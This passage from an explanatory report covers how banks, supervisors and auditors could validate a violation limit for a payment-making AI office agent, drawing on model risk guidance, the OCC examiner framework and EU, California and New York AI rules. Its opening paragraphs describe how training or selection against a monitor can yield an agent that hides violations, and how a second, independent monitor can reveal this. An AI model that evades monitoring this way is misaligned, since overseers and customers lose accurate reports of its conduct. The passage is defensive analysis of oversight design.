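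Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning, partly because of results like this one. The office company could extend this principle by keeping the monitor that checks its limit entirely separate from training. After every update, it would also have to measure again what share of violations the monitor detects, using planted violations that weren't used in training. But the best monitor is often the best source of feedback for training, so the company would be giving up an easy way to make the agent safer.

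The separation can also fail indirectly. If the company trains 20 versions of its agent and releases the one with the fewest detected violations, it selects for versions that are good at evading that monitor, even though the monitor wasn't used in training. A second monitor that relies on different evidence, such as bank records instead of the agent's notes, can reveal this. If the number of violations detected by the first monitor falls sharply but the number detected by the second doesn't, the agent has probably become better at hiding violations rather than avoiding them.

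## Who checks the numbers, and what do current rules require?

The main rules for banks and for developers of advanced AI do not require anyone to state an acceptable probability of a violation by an AI agent. Bank supervisors do have a well-tested method, called model validation, for checking numbers that a company calculates about itself. They developed it for tools such as value at risk models, and in April 2026 they left AI agents out of it.

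### How model validation works

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk in April 2011. Bankers know it by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). In April 2026, the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), but kept its main elements.

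One element is conceptual soundness: whether a model's design, assumptions and data make sense for its purpose. Nobody can judge a language model by reading its equations, and for models that are hard to assess in theory the agencies accept other evidence, such as a comparison with other models. For the office agent, it is easier to examine the reasoning that connects the evidence to the limit. The company's case for its severe limit assumes that the approval system lets through at most 1 in 2,000 of the wrong payments above $1 million that the agent attempts. Suppose the company measured this with crude test invoices, and staff really approve 1 in 20 of the invoices that are convincing enough to deceive the agent. The probability of a catastrophic payment is then

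1/100,000 × 1/20 = 5 in 10 million,

which is 100 times the limit and means about one such payment a year. A good reviewer could spot the weakness before the first one.

Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what actually happened, and backtesting is one form of it. The office company already counts its violations, so a validator helps most by checking what goes into the count. In the company's hypothetical record for July to September, monitoring found 6 violations in 500,000 episodes and had caught 80 of 100 planted cases. Suppose a validator plants 100 cases that the monitoring team has never seen, and monitoring catches only 60. The estimated violation probability rises from 1.5 to 2 in 100,000. An agent at the limit would now average three detected violations instead of four, so the amber zone begins at six instead of eight. The record therefore moves from green to amber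 with the same six detected violations.

Ongoing monitoring checks whether a model still performs as expected when products, customers or conditions change. In 2011 supervisors expected banks to review each model at least once a year. If the company updates its agent every month, an annual review would miss eleven of the year's twelve versions. Under the 2026 guidance, the timing can depend partly on how often and how much a model changes. In an emergency, a bank can also use a model before validation if it watches the model more closely or limits its use. The office company could similarly release an urgent security fix at once but cap payments at $1,000 until the validators have finished.

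All of this depends on what the agencies call "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by people with enough expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. A validator without expertise could check the company's arithmetic but miss that the planted cases were too easy. To be independent, the office company's validators should report to someone other than the head of the product. They also need the standing that JPMorgan's model reviewers lacked.

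The agencies also advise banks to look for faults that several models share because they use the same data, assumptions or methods. Suppose the office company uses the same language model to run the agent, search transcripts for violations and summarise invoices for the people who approve large payments. A forged invoice that gets past the agent may also get past both checks, even if each of the three systems did well when validators tested it alone. An inventory listing each system's underlying model would make this dependence easy to see.

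### What changed in April 2026

Supervisory guidance never had the force of law, but examiners used the 2011 version as a standard when they criticised banks. Under the new version, non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", though a footnote still allows action against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor model risk management. A bank that lost heavily through an agent it had never tested could still face such action, but a supervisor would find it harder to object to the missing tests before any loss occurred.

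Another footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". They add that a bank should use its own risk management to determine suitable controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover.

Oddly, for a bank that uses the office agent, the guidance would cover one of the agent's safeguards but not the evidence that the agent meets its limit. The footnote excludes the agent itself. The block on payments above $1 million is probably excluded too, since the agencies don't count fixed rules as models. They also don't count simple arithmetic, such as dividing the agent's violations by its episodes to estimate its violation rate. A conventional statistical filter that scores payments for fraud would be covered.

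A reasonable case for the exclusion is that the 2011 approach assumed models that stayed much the same for months and gave the same answer to the same input, and that detailed rules for agents could be out of date within a year. But supervisors and banks have the least experience with a technology when it is new. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, criticizes the agencies for leaving bankers to sort out agentic AI for themselves. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies.

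In April the agencies also said that "in the near future" they would issue a request for information about banks' use of AI, including agents. Such a request invites comments and often comes before new guidance. The agencies do not appear to have published it by early December.

### The framework for bank examiners

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its own examiners, which it announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following a recent executive order, the agency now uses "super intelligence" for what US law calls artificial intelligence, so the term doesn't imply that the systems are smarter than people.

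The framework has sixteen components in six groups, which the OCC calls pillars. Human review and cybersecurity each appear in two pillars. The last column shows how each pillar applies to the office agent.

| Pillar | Components | For the office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | Which emails and payments the agent may send |
| Risk | Risk classification | What a wrong payment or a leaked document would cost |
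| Control | Human review, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity | Payment caps and approvals |
| Oversight | Governance, human review, performance monitoring, reporting | Who counts violations and who hears about them |
| Resilience | Operational resilience, cybersecurity | How quickly staff can stop every copy |
| Assurance | Testing, documentation, vendor risk, internal audit | Trial results and the detection share |

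The OCC suggests stricter controls where a failure would do more harm. A bank may classify a system by its potential consequences, how much agency people have given it and how closely they oversee it, rather than by how advanced the technology is, so a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. This approach is sensible, and it would put the office agent in a high tier even if its underlying model were modest. But the tier only determines how much care a bank takes. It doesn't set an acceptable violation probability, so two agents in the top tier could have probabilities of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million.

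Some details come closer to a violation limit. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists whether an action is reversible among the factors a bank could consider when it classifies a system. It also reports that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. Model risk management still has a limited role, according to the summary. Some of its principles "may be instructive", with the timing and independence of checks adapted to systems that give varying answers and change continuously.

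The OCC does not require banks to define a separate risk appetite for these systems. A risk appetite is the amount of risk a bank is willing to accept, so a violation limit would be part of one. The argument against a separate one is that a misdirected payment costs the same whether a clerk or an agent sent it, and a single limit on operational losses can cover both. But when the total is large, it can be hard to notice that an agent is getting worse. Suppose a bank's clerks make 2,000 wrong payments a year and its agent makes 20. If the agent's errors triple, the total rises by 40, from 2,020 to 2,060, which is less than the ordinary year-to-year variation of about 45. A bank's board can still set a separate limit, and it would be wise to do so for any agent that moves money.

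The framework does not bind banks. They need not even use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). It may still influence them, since banks usually follow such guidance closely, according to Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026). Examiners were asking about AI well before November. The Daily Record (2026) reported in June that they wanted to know about human oversight, vendors, subcontractors and plans for failures, but were not yet telling banks what to do. By October they were also asking whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems, according to Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes's *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (2026).

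State examiners have their own guide to inspecting AI, which the Conference of State Bank Supervisors published on 16 September 2026 for use at state-chartered banks and other state-licensed financial firms, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the guide contains questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, most of them small. The office company might deal with these examiners directly if it moved customers' money itself, because that usually requires a state licence.

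### What AI laws ask for

Outside banking, the closest rules to a violation limit cover risk acceptance criteria, the tests a developer uses to decide whether a risk is low enough to accept. The European Union, California and New York all address these criteria, but none requires a maximum probability.

The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Developers who sign this chapter must define measurable tiers for each large-scale risk, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. They must base the tiers on what a model can do, and may add estimates of risk. They must also explain how they use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin for errors and changes.

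Unlike the American laws, the code requires signatories to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm. But the estimate can be in words, such as "unlikely". For an agent with 2 million episodes a year, "unlikely" could describe a violation probability of 1 in 100 (20,000 violations a year) or 1 in 100,000 (20 violations a year).

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework that includes the thresholds they use to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It quantifies the harm but not "foreseeable" or "material", and each developer chooses its own thresholds. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its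 own framework.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version legislators passed in 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That would have been an acceptance criterion, though courts would have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant. Amendments agreed with the governor dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. Developers must publish a framework with thresholds they choose themselves and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them.

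None of these rules would cover the office agent's ordinary violations. They apply to developers of the most advanced models and deal with disasters. A wrong payment of $1 million, for example, is a thousandth of California's threshold. The office company's obligations would come from older law, such as data protection and contract law, which doesn't set a violation probability either.

### Who should validate the limit?

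The company that runs the agent has the best access to evidence. Its staff can read the transcripts, test a new version the same day and ask a customer whether a payment was authorised. It also has the strongest reason to find that the limit has been met. A separate validation team reduces this conflict of interest, but the US agencies now say that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is rather than how a bank organises it, which spares small firms the cost of a separate department. Managers can also overrule a separate team, as they did at JPMorgan, so in-house validation deserves less trust when missing the limit would delay an important release.

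An outside auditor has no product to sell and can compare several companies. But if the company chooses and pays the auditor, it can look for a favourable one. Suppose an auditor's test has a 5% chance of passing an agent whose violation probability is just above the limit. A company that hires five auditors in turn, each with new trials, and publishes only the best report has a 23% chance of getting a pass (1 − 0.95⁵). The company could avoid suspicion of doing this by announcing each audit before it starts and publishing every result. Better still, its customers or insurer could choose the auditor.

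Audits also become outdated quickly when the agent changes every month. They are most useful for checking things that should change slowly, such as the definition of a violation, and for measuring the detection share with planted cases that the company hasn't seen. The EU code commits developers to outside evaluation of their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. California and New York only require developers to describe how they use outside assessors.

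A supervisor can make a bad record cost a firm money, which neither of the others can do. Bank supervisors do this by raising the capital multiplier. The office company has no capital requirement, but a supervisor could lower the agent's payment cap from $50,000 to $10,000 in the amber zone and restore it when the count improves. The company would lose business while its record was poor, and each mistake would cost customers less. A supervisor could also require every firm to use the same definition of a violation, and could notice when one faulty update affected many firms.

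However, penalties can discourage a company from looking for violations. A bank's losses appear in its accounts whether or not anyone looks for them, but the office company finds many violations only by searching. Suppose the agent commits 20 violations a year and the supervisor charges $50,000 for each known one. Improving detection from 50% to 90% would reveal eight more and cost the company $400,000. The supervisor can remove this disincentive by charging for the estimated total number of violations instead of the number known, and by having an independent party measure the share that the company detects. Better detection then leaves the average charge unchanged.

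Supervision also depends on politics. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked federal regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, arguing that the policies could obstruct oversight of AI risks. An office company outside banking has no such supervisor. An insurer could do part of a supervisor's job by charging more after a bad year, but American Banker notes that standard policies still leave large gaps in coverage for generative AI.

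Whoever does the checking needs data that may belong to three different firms. The office company typically rents its language model from a developer and sells the agent to customers:

| Information | Model developer | Office company | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the language model | Yes | If the developer announces them | Seldom |
| Number of episodes | No, only calls to the model | Yes | Its own |
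| Whether a payment was authorised | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| The same fault at other companies | Partly | No | No |

None of them can calculate the violation probability well alone. If the agent commits 20 violations, the office company might find 12 and customers 15, with 9 on both lists. A validator who can see both lists would know of 18. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies acknowledge that banks face this problem with models they buy from vendors, who may not reveal their code, data or methods. They still consider it sound practice for the bank to understand how the model works and to compare its outputs with actual results.

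Contracts can provide much of the missing access. The office company could require the developer to announce every model change in advance and require customers to report wrong payments within 30 days. Customers may reasonably refuse to let the developer or a rival's auditor read their email, but an auditor bound by confidentiality could match payment records and report only the totals.

The most practical way to check the office agent's ordinary limit is for the company's own validators to test every update and for an auditor chosen by the company's customers to check the definition and the detection share once a year. A bank that buys the agent can require both in the contract, and the bank's examiners can ask to see the results. For the severe limit, the auditor should inspect the payment block and try to get wrong payments past the people who approve them.
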